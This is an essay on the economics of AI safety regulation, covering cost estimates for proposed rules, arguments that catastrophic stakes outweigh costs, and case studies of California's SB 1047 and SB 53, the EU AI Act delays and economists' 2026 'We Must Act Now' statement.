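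But a lack of training can't be the whole explanation, because Upadhyay and colleagues knew the relevant economics and applied it only to the benefits of public analogs. They cite the economist Kenneth Arrow, who argued that companies invest too little in inventions because others can copy them, to show that public analogs would help safety research. Arrow's argument also implies that forcing developers to publish something rivals can learn from would weaken their reason to invest, but the paper doesn't apply it there.

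### Missing data, haste and politics

Outsiders have little data on how long a developer's tests take or how much revenue the developer loses when a release is late. This is a poor reason to give no estimate, because a researcher can always publish a rough range. Researchers can also do a break-even analysis without data on harm, because it starts from the costs.

Safety researchers probably leave economic effects out partly because they are short of time. Joel Becker is a former economist who works at METR, which measures what AI systems can do. In *Economists, mobilize*, he describes expert groups such as METR as being in a "frankly insane state of triage" and adds that some of the most basic questions go unanswered. People that busy have to leave something out, but time pressure alone doesn't explain why they would leave out economics in particular.

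Many proposals are also too vague for anyone to estimate their costs. Nobody can estimate the cost of an international inspection agency, for example, before deciding what it will inspect and how often. Researchers may reasonably expect government analysts to estimate the costs once there is a detailed rule, but if the proposal is for a statute, that analysis may never happen.

There is little direct evidence that researchers hide costs for fear of helping opponents. Upadhyay and colleagues write that criticism over innovation killed California's SB 1047, President Biden's executive order on AI and a proposed six-month pause in AI development. This account is too simple, because a new president with different policies revoked the order, and the pause was proposed in an open letter rather than a bill. Still, anyone who believes such criticism killed these proposals has a motive to publish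 small costs and leave out large ones. The analog paper fits that pattern, but an equally good innocent explanation is that trade secrets, unlike computing, have no list price. A survey could ask researchers whether they have ever dropped a cost estimate from a paper, and why.

### The argument that the stakes dwarf any cost

Some people think the danger from AI is so large that costs hardly matter. Winter and Bullock make a strong case for one version of this view. They assume there is a real possibility that, within ten years, AI will change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. They also assume that nobody knows what such AI will be able to do, that governments will have to oversee it in some way, and that preparing to do so takes years.

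If all of this is true, almost anything that slightly improves the odds of a good outcome is worth paying for. Winter and Bullock therefore want governments to spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on preparation, such as hiring experts, testing models and gathering information. They argue that even if there is a 95% chance that the money is wasted, the other 5% justifies the cost a thousand times over.

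Rough numbers show how far this goes. Suppose that a bad outcome would cost the United States ten years of output, or about $310 trillion, and that a program has a 5% chance of making that outcome 0.1 percentage points less likely:

5% × 0.1% × $310 trillion ≈ $15.5 billion

The argument supports generous but limited spending, since a $1 billion program easily passes this test and a $100 billion program fails it. To be worth a thousand times its cost, the $1 billion program would have to make the bad outcome about 6.5 percentage points less likely if it worked.

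The argument also doesn't excuse anyone from counting the losses that rules cause. Winter and Bullock apply it to taxpayers' money and say that harm to innovation still matters. They accept, for instance, that barriers to nuclear power have probably led to hundreds of thousands of early deaths from air pollution. They are also unpersuaded by the idea that extinction is an infinite loss and therefore justifies any precaution. AI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, so delaying it could also lead to an infinite loss, and comparing two infinite losses doesn't help anyone choose.

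The weak point in safety researchers' argument is their claim that the measures they recommend would barely affect innovation. They say, for instance, that audits are a fairly small burden if governments design them well. In the audit example, however, the wait costs far more than the fees. The burden therefore depends heavily on the design, and economic analysis is one way to find out which designs are cheap.

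Winter and Bullock also consider the objection that agencies with more capacity will regulate more, perhaps unwisely. They would rely on elected officials to prevent this. An economist would count the remaining risk as a cost of the program. For example, if a program made a bad rule costing $50 billion two percentage points more likely, its expected cost would rise by $1 billion.

People who think the stakes are even higher still need to compare costs, because higher stakes make every safety rule look better without helping them choose between rules. Some resources are scarce whatever the stakes. Suppose a government can hire only 200 people who can test frontier models. If checking every developer's security would take 120 of them and testing whether models help people make weapons would take 150, the government can't do both jobs fully. The opportunity cost of each job is less safety somewhere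 else. Winter and Bullock report that the American and European governments are already struggling to hire AI experts.

Costs also influence whether a rule passes and what it covers. Winter and Bullock recommend their own measures partly because more sweeping ones, such as a treaty against frontier AI, have no realistic chance of becoming law soon. They think legislators probably added a $100 million threshold for training costs to SB 1047 to reassure start-ups. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million.

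The bill would not have covered that model even without the dollar threshold, because it also had a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and $6 million paid for far fewer than that. But the story shows that legislators respond to worries about cost whether or not anyone has measured it. If they had had an estimate of what the bill would cost a start-up, they could at least have considered paying that cost instead of exempting every cheap model.

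Advocates without their own figures will also find it harder to correct an opponent's. CEPS could rebut the €31 billion estimate for Europe's AI Act because it had its own figures.

### What economists leave out

Becker makes the opposite complaint, that economists neglect what AI may soon be able to do. *Economists, mobilize* quotes Becker's colleague Tom Cunningham, who sees a more than 10% chance that AI will outperform people at virtually all non-physical tasks within ten years. Cunningham thinks economists should treat this as urgently as the Second World War or Covid-19.

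Becker thinks detailed studies of past AI systems matter much less than the questions of how soon AI could greatly speed up AI research, how quickly superintelligence might follow, and what governments should do about it. Becker suggests randomized trials of AI on real technical work and repeated surveys of how much it helps technical workers. Few people work on these questions, so a good economist could contribute quickly.

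This is a fair criticism of the evidence behind the audit example. The survey by Brynjolfsson and colleagues helps estimate what users lose from a delay now, but gives little idea of what they would lose if the delayed model could do a scientist's job.

Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, argues in *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI* that economists learn separate habits for thinking about labor and capital, such as machines, and that neither set fits an AI that can do any mental work. When a country's population grows, for example, the new people buy things as well as make them, so demand and production rise together. Byrnes expects something similar if companies can build huge numbers of capable AI systems, which would let the economy grow extraordinarily fast, but an economist who thinks of AI as one more machine won't expect that growth.

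One reader objected that people are the final consumers in an economy and AI systems are not. Byrnes replied that people also spend money on ambitious projects, such as rockets, and that AI systems could spend it on goals their makers gave them, such as curing cancer.

Economists disagreed about the post. One professor of economics wrote that colleagues typically assume AI will always be a tool that people use. Another reader pointed out that most academics in every field doubt that superintelligence will arrive soon, and that a growing group of economists takes the possibility seriously. Byrnes agreed that many computer scientists are just as mistaken. These are all opinions from people who chose to comment on a forum. Researchers could test whether learning economics causes the problem by questioning students before and after their first few courses and comparing them with students of other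 subjects.

Some people in the AI safety community consider the economics of advanced AI overrated. They think that economics inclines people to expect little change, and that it matters only in a narrow range of futures, where AI transforms the economy without killing everyone or ending scarcity. That may be a reasonable criticism of long-range economic forecasts, but it is a weaker objection to estimating the cost of a rule, because a rule passed this year has costs this year whichever future follows.

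Expecting too little of AI can bias the analysis of a rule in either direction. An economist who assumes that next year's models will be slightly better chatbots will underestimate both what users lose from a delay and what could go wrong if nobody tests the models. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

### Learning to do the analysis

Siegmann's agenda is a useful overview for economists new to AI policy. It covers subsidies and restrictions, competition between developers, the sharing of safety information, chip supply, and forecasting. It dates from August 2023, and economists have since written about several of its questions, including how companies race and when to delay a new technology.

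Siegmann hopes that better forecasts could improve AI policy the way the social cost of carbon, an estimate of the harm from one more ton of carbon dioxide, improved climate policy. But Siegmann warns that AI may develop faster than the climate changes and be harder to quantify. It is also hard to find a unit for the harm from AI. A ton of carbon dioxide causes the same warming whoever emits it, but two models trained with the same computing power can differ greatly in how dangerous they are.

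A guide on the Effective Altruism Forum, *How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?*, advises economists to start any project by asking people in policy, governance and technical AI which economic research would make their work easier. It also suggests ways to find a mentor and lists questions to work on. One question builds on a 2015 result in contract theory, which favors simple contracts that pay an agent a fixed share of what it produces. The result assumes that the agent can't severely harm the employer, so the question is what to do when the agent is an AI that can. According to the guide, AI wrote some of the listed questions, so it is worth checking whether anyone has already answered them.

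Formal teaching on the economics of transformative AI is still fairly new. A reader of Byrnes's post mentions a summer class at Stanford, mostly for graduate students, and a course from BlueDot, which trains people for work on AI safety. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, directs a research initiative on the subject, according to the podcast Clearer Thinking. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* counts roughly 15 to 20 fellowships in AI governance and policy. The research organization GovAI reports that people from its programs went on in 2025 to Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the UK AI Security Institute, among other places.

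A course on transformative AI will probably spend more time on growth and jobs than on how to put a dollar value on a rule's effects. Safety researchers can learn much of how to do this by rechecking published estimates in a spreadsheet, which is enough to find the tenfold errors in the figures for California's privacy rules. With a little practice, they can estimate the cost of paperwork and delay, and list the effects that still have no dollar estimate.

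An economist is needed when the answer depends on how other people react, such as when a rule could raise prices, keep companies out of a market or move work abroad. The analog rule needs one because its largest cost depends on what customers and rivals do with the published models. A rule that makes eight companies publish a document they already write probably doesn't need one.

The right specialist depends on the rule. An industrial organization economist can help with market entry and a trade economist with chip controls. Either will be most useful before the researcher has settled the rule's details, when it is still easy to move an audit from before release to after it. The economist will also need the researcher's help, because economic analysis can't show what share of dangerous models a test would catch.

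## How economists have changed arguments about AI policy

An economist can affect an argument about AI policy by changing how people frame the question, by supplying a number, or by changing what a government decides. The last is the hardest to prove. A citation shows only that one researcher knew of another's work, and a government may act soon after an economist's report for other reasons. The best evidence is a document in which the decision-makers give an economic argument as their reason.

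### What is a small risk worth avoiding?

People used to argue mostly about whether an AI catastrophe was likely, and anyone who thought it unlikely could ignore the risk. Jones asks how much a society should pay to avoid the risk even if it is small, and begins with a comparison to Covid-19. The United States gave up about 4% of its GDP to deal with a mortality risk of around 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade or two is at least that large, so a similar effort could make sense.

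Comparing the cost of the pandemic response with the value of the lives at risk shows little about what voters would pay in advance for protection from a danger they can't see. The cost in 2020 was 4% of GDP, or about $2,500 per person, while avoiding a 0.3% risk of death is worth $30,000 per person at the usual $10 million per life. But the government didn't choose that cost. The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson found that visits to American businesses fell by 60% early in the pandemic, and that legal restrictions explained only 7 percentage points of the fall, because most people stayed home when they could see the danger.

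Posner put the question this way in 2004, before Jones did, and Shulman and Thornley later made the ordinary cost-benefit case to longtermists. Jones brought this framing to mainstream economists. According to a newspaper column in DT Next, Jones at first thought the question "too open-ended to be usefully addressed by standard economics."

Other economists have since cited Jones's papers on AI risk. Gan cites both in the 2026 study of how fast to develop AI, and *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) lists the spending paper among its references. Gan's study shows the change in the question, because Gan asks how much customers should give up to make a catastrophe less likely. But Gan took the main risk figures from the AI Futures Project, and there is no evidence that Jones's papers prompted the study.

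Jones's estimates spread further among people who already worried about AI. A post on a forum for effective altruists, *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude, or factors of ten), summarizes Jones as recommending that the United States spend 1–8% of GDP, "or roughly $290 billion to $1.5 trillion per year" (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025). The upper figure is wrong, because if 1% of GDP is $290 billion, 8% is $2.3 trillion. The post also repeats the apparent confusion of years with decades in Jones's model. Correcting that gives a quick lower bound of about $56 billion a year. That would still be far more than anyone spends on AI safety, but the gap would be closer to two orders of magnitude than three.

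Jones helped change the question and supplied numbers that advocates repeat, but nobody can show that this work influenced a policy decision. No government has adopted a spending target based on the model, and American spending on AI safety research remains a tiny fraction of 1% of GDP.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

In California, economic objections clearly did change a law, though economists had little to do with it.

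SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Developers would have needed safety protocols before training, a way to shut the model down, and an outside auditor. A new state board would have written further rules. Fines could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used for training, or $10 million for a $100 million model, and 30% for a repeat offense.

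The bill passed the State Assembly by 49 votes to 15, but Nancy Pelosi, who represents San Francisco in Congress, criticized it as a threat to innovation, according to JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024). The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued that it would hurt start-ups, universities and developers who share their models openly. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, replied that the $100 million threshold would spare most start-ups, according to West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California's contentious AI safety bill* (2024). Anthropic used the terms of cost-benefit analysis when it told the governor that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but it offered this as a judgment, without dollar figures for either.

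Newsom's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) also gives no cost figures. Its only economic statistic is that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, which shows how much the state could lose but not how much of that the bill would have put at risk.

Newsom made two conflicting economic arguments. He said that the bill might curtail innovation, which is a reason to regulate fewer companies, and that smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous as large ones, which is a reason to regulate more. In a reply published by the California State Senate, Senator Wiener complained that the governor's criticisms amounted to saying that the bill "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far".

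Newsom then asked Li and two other academics to lead a study of how the state should govern frontier AI. None of the three is an economist, although some economists gave early feedback. The resulting report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), still relies on economic ideas. It recommends burdens in proportion to the risk and warns against requirements that unfairly help established companies. It also argues that AI companies could become more transparent with little or no harm to innovation, since they already produce most of the information for their own use. Bommasani and colleagues state this as a strong belief but don't estimate the harm.

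They also describe the cost of doing nothing, where an economist's review would have helped. They write that the failure to secure the early internet now costs the United States "millions of dollars annually", but in the next sentence they put consumers' losses at 0.9–4.1% of GDP, which would be between $260 billion and $1.2 trillion a year for an economy of $29 trillion.

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law in September 2025. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, provides the link missing in Jones's case. It describes the bill as an attempt to carry out the expert report's recommendations, and lists changes that Wiener made "to address opposition concerns". These changes removed the independent audits due to start in 2030, raised the revenue threshold for the strictest duties from $100 million to $500 million,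 and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

| Objection | Veto message | Expert report | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy duties slow innovation | Yes, without an estimate | Burdens should match the risk | No audits, smaller fines |
| Costs fall hardest on small companies | Not mentioned | Avoid rules that favor established companies | Strictest duties only above $500 million in revenue |
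| Small developers can build dangerous models | Yes | Avoid thresholds based only on a developer's size | Small frontier developers publish a shorter report |
| Different rules in each state raise costs | A California-only law may be justified | Align with other governments | State may accept equivalent federal rules |

The third objection also came from business. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups told legislators that the law should depend on a model's risk rather than its developer's size, and quoted the expert report in support. This change would benefit large developers by putting their smaller rivals under the same duties. The argument can still be right, and Bommasani and colleagues did not stand to gain in this way. But they also wrote that a threshold based on revenue may be appropriate if the aim is to protect start-ups, which Wiener could have quoted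 in reply.

Nobody published an estimate of how much money these concessions would save or how much they would reduce safety. Dropping the audits may save little, because Illinois will require yearly outside audits of large developers from 2028 and the same companies operate in both states. The smaller fine may matter more. If complying with the law cost a developer $2 million, a single $1 million fine would be cheaper, although the fine applies to each violation and the company's reputation would also suffer.

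Anthropic supported SB 53 and wrote that it would formalize what the company and many of its competitors already did. That suggests that compliance would cost little, but also that the immediate benefit would be small. Anthropic argued that competition could push developers to cut back on their voluntary safety work, so the benefit would come from preventing those cuts. Economic models of AI races support this argument, but the legislature had no estimate of how likely the cuts were.

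The final text of *California SB 53* (2025), archived in AGORA, begins with the declaration that California leads the world in AI innovation. Newsom had begun the veto message with much the same point.

### Draghi and Europe's deadlines

Before 2024, supporters of the EU's AI Act mostly argued about safety and fundamental rights, and opponents about compliance costs. Mario Draghi, an economist who had led the European Central Bank and the Italian government, made the law part of a larger argument about why Europe was growing more slowly than the United States.

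Draghi's report on European competitiveness, which the European Commission had requested, called in September 2024 for €750–800 billion a year in extra investment. Draghi blamed part of Europe's weakness in technology on its rules, counting around 100 laws aimed at technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. These counts show that the system is complicated, but they don't measure the burden on companies, because a law can be cheap or expensive to obey and ten regulators in ten countries may each deal with different companies.

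Draghi's best-known figure on the cost of digital rules concerns the GDPR, Europe's privacy law. In a September 2025 speech, he cited research finding that the GDPR had raised the cost of data for European companies by about 20% compared with American ones. This is a serious estimate for the GDPR, but it doesn't show what the AI Act's high-risk rules would cost, because those rules hadn't taken effect and require different work.

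In the same speech, Draghi called for a pause in the high-risk rules until their drawbacks were better understood. This is an option value argument. As with a pause in AI development, the delay helps only if someone uses the time to learn, for example by measuring what companies spend as they prepare for the rules.

In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause, and the Commission publicly refused. Draghi spoke in September, and in November the Commission used its Digital Omnibus to propose postponing the high-risk duties.

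The documents partly support this account. The Competitiveness Compass, the Commission's economic plan of January 2025, names Draghi's report as its starting point and promises to simplify EU law and cut companies' administrative work by at least 25%. The Digital Omnibus is part of that program. Draghi's report therefore clearly changed how the Commission described its task, and it helped create the program that brought the postponement.

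But the Commission also said it moved the AI Act's dates because the technical standards weren't ready. The standards were late regardless of Draghi's views, and companies were lobbying hard for more time. Draghi's support probably made the delay easier to defend, because companies that would benefit were no longer the only ones asking for it. It is impossible to tell from the public record whether the Commission would have kept the original dates without his speech.

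### "We Must Act Now"

On July 13, 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers published a statement about AI and the economy. The first signatories included 16 Nobel laureates according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), or 15 according to BNN Bloomberg's *Over 200 experts call for urgent action to tackle AI’s economic impact* (2026). The organizers were Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford, Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto, Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia and Tom Cunningham of METR.

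The statement is only 88 words long and makes three claims:

- AI may become radically more powerful within ten years.
- This could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster, with risks such as large-scale job losses and opportunities such as much higher living standards.
- Economists, policymakers and technology leaders must act now to understand these changes, and to build the "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that would steer AI toward complementing people and benefiting society.

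Many economists had treated AI as another technology that would raise productivity slowly. The signatories asked what governments should prepare for if that view turns out to be wrong. They gave no probabilities or costs and proposed no particular policies.

This helped them attract signatories who rarely agree. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* lists Paul Krugman on the left and Niall Ferguson and Tyler Cowen on the right, and reports that nearly 2,000 people had signed within days. Cowen later argued that AI could stay lightly regulated for now, so signing evidently doesn't commit anyone to early regulation. The Next Web's *200 economists just admitted they can’t see* calls the signatures more interesting than the warning. That seems right, because they show that concern about fast economic change has spread beyond the AI industry.

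### Should governments steer?

John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, attacked the statement on X and then in a podcast from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Cochrane agrees that AI could be one of the defining technologies of the age, but objects that the signatories ask governments to steer AI while admitting that nobody understands what it will do.

Cochrane's best point is that the statement doesn't name a market failure or show how a rule would correct one. The omission matters most for jobs, the statement's first example of a risk. When a cheaper method reduces a worker's income, the loss is not an externality in the usual sense, because customers gain from lower prices. A government can also help the worker without steering the technology.

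The objection is weaker for other dangers. A company that releases a model useful to terrorists puts outsiders at risk, which is the kind of market failure Cochrane asks for. Cochrane also asks what market failure is holding back research on AI's effects. One answer is that such research, like safety research, is easy to copy. Another is that AI companies hold much of the best data.

Two historical examples in the podcast need qualification. Cochrane observes that no regulator told Orville Wright how to set the flaps. That is true of 1903, but by the 1920s American aviation companies were asking for federal safety rules because they thought passengers wouldn't fly without them. Cochrane also says that 70% of Americans worked on farms in 1900. About 40% of workers did, though his argument that most of their descendants found other jobs holds with either number.

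Cochrane fears that a regulator with the power to approve models would use it to censor their output. Ryan Bourne, the podcast's host, notes that at least two of the signatories support approval before release, much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. The risk of censorship is real, and legislators could reduce it by letting the regulator review models only for a short list of dangers, such as help with making weapons.

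Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT who signed the statement, thinks steering is necessary because the companies have the wrong goal. He describes the pursuit of artificial general intelligence as an agenda for removing people from meaningful work. His view goes well beyond the statement, which he and Cowen could both sign because it doesn't specify what steering would involve.

No evidence links the statement to any later policy. Bourne and Cochrane discuss an executive order in which Newsom tells California's agencies to look for early signs of job losses and to consider responses such as subsidized employment and worker-owned companies. They treat it as an example of what steering could mean, not as a result of the statement. The White House accord of September 2026 covers safety teams and outside auditors, which the statement doesn't mention.

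### Economists who work for AI companies

Korinek joined Anthropic's economic research team in March 2026, four months before the statement, according to The Standard's *Nobel laureates among more than 200 experts urging action*. The organizers disclosed this in their announcement and described Korinek as on leave from the university. The signatories also included OpenAI's finance chief, Google DeepMind's chief scientist and one of Anthropic's founders. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *We are driving in the fog* that the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic signed too.

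Economists have good reasons to take jobs at AI companies. There they can see what millions of people use the company's models for, which outsiders mostly can't, and they can warn its leaders about effects that engineers might miss.

Economists who work for AI companies have an obvious conflict of interest, but it's unclear which way it biases their estimates. A company that wants investors has a reason to say AI will be enormously powerful. If it fears regulation, it also has a reason to say workers will be fine. Cochrane suspects that companies with hundreds of billions of dollars invested in models and data centers also want rules that keep competitors out. Because these motives conflict, readers can't simply adjust a company economist's estimate up or down.

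Selective publication is probably a bigger danger than false results. A company can publish a study of how much time its chatbot saves and withhold one on the jobs it replaces, and every published number would still be correct. *Wired* reported in December 2025 that Cunningham had left OpenAI's economic research team over such a concern. In a parting message, Cunningham reportedly described a growing tension between rigorous analysis and advocating for the company. OpenAI responded that it had expanded the scope of its economic research.

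Cunningham now works at METR, which tests AI models. An evaluator has less to gain from the sale of any model, but it still has interests. METR relies on AI companies for early access to their models, and its work matters more if people believe that AI is quickly becoming powerful. Cochrane similarly suggests that university economists who say nobody understands AI are asking for research money. Cato also has an interest, since it exists to promote limited government.

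Readers can check a result more easily when the data come from someone without a stake in AI. Brynjolfsson's Canaries Dashboard uses records from the payroll company ADP, covering 4.6 million workers in more than 730 occupations. Lichtenberg reports that the dashboard shows employment falling by more than 4% a year among workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI. An AI company could make its research more credible by letting outsiders use the data behind it and promising to publish whatever they find.

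### Economists who disagree, and a forecast that was too low

Even with good payroll data, economists have to decide which jobs count as exposed to AI. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment company Apollo, compared five measures, according to Lichtenberg. Two are based on what people do with Claude and with Microsoft's Copilot. The others are based on experts' judgments, ChatGPT's ratings, and the skills employers mention in job advertisements. Slok found that the five measures disagree most about the jobs people worry about most, such as telemarketers, tax preparers and writers. A researcher who switches measures could therefore get a different answer from the same payroll records.

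Economists also differ in their forecasts of AI's total effect on jobs. In a Wall Street Journal survey of 16 leading economists a month before the statement, eight expected AI to cause no net change in jobs, five expected losses and three expected growth, according to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026).

The gap is wider for economic growth. Bourne suggests that most economists would call an extra half a percentage point of growth a year a big effect, while technologists talk about growth of 10–20% a year. After ten years, an economy that grew by 2.5% a year instead of 2% would be about 5% larger than it would have been, while one that grew by 10% a year would be more than twice as large.

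Acemoglu made one of the lowest well-known forecasts in 2024. It multiplies the share of tasks that AI would affect within ten years by the average cost saving on each:

4.6% × 14.4% ≈ 0.66%

Acemoglu's result is the total rise in productivity over the decade, not the annual rise. The 4.6% share of tasks is small because he assumed that AI could help with about a fifth of tasks and would be profitable to use for less than a quarter of those. If AI could profitably do 20% of all tasks at the same saving, the productivity gain would be 2.9%. The forecast runs into the 2030s, so it hasn't failed yet, but its inputs come from studies of much weaker AI systems. Lichtenberg writes that recent advances have made Acemoglu more worried about disruption in the near term.

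An older forecast has clearly failed. In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane tried to work out which jobs computers would take over, and thought truck drivers were fairly safe. A driver turning left across oncoming traffic has to handle so much information at once that Levy and Murnane found it hard to imagine anyone writing rules for a computer to follow.

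Six years later, Google revealed that its self-driving cars had covered 140,000 miles with a person ready to take over. Its sister company Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Levy and Murnane were right that nobody could write down all the rules, but they underestimated what machines could do because they did not foresee that a computer could learn much of the task from examples. Their forecast has held up better for employment, since most professional drivers still have their jobs more than twenty years later.
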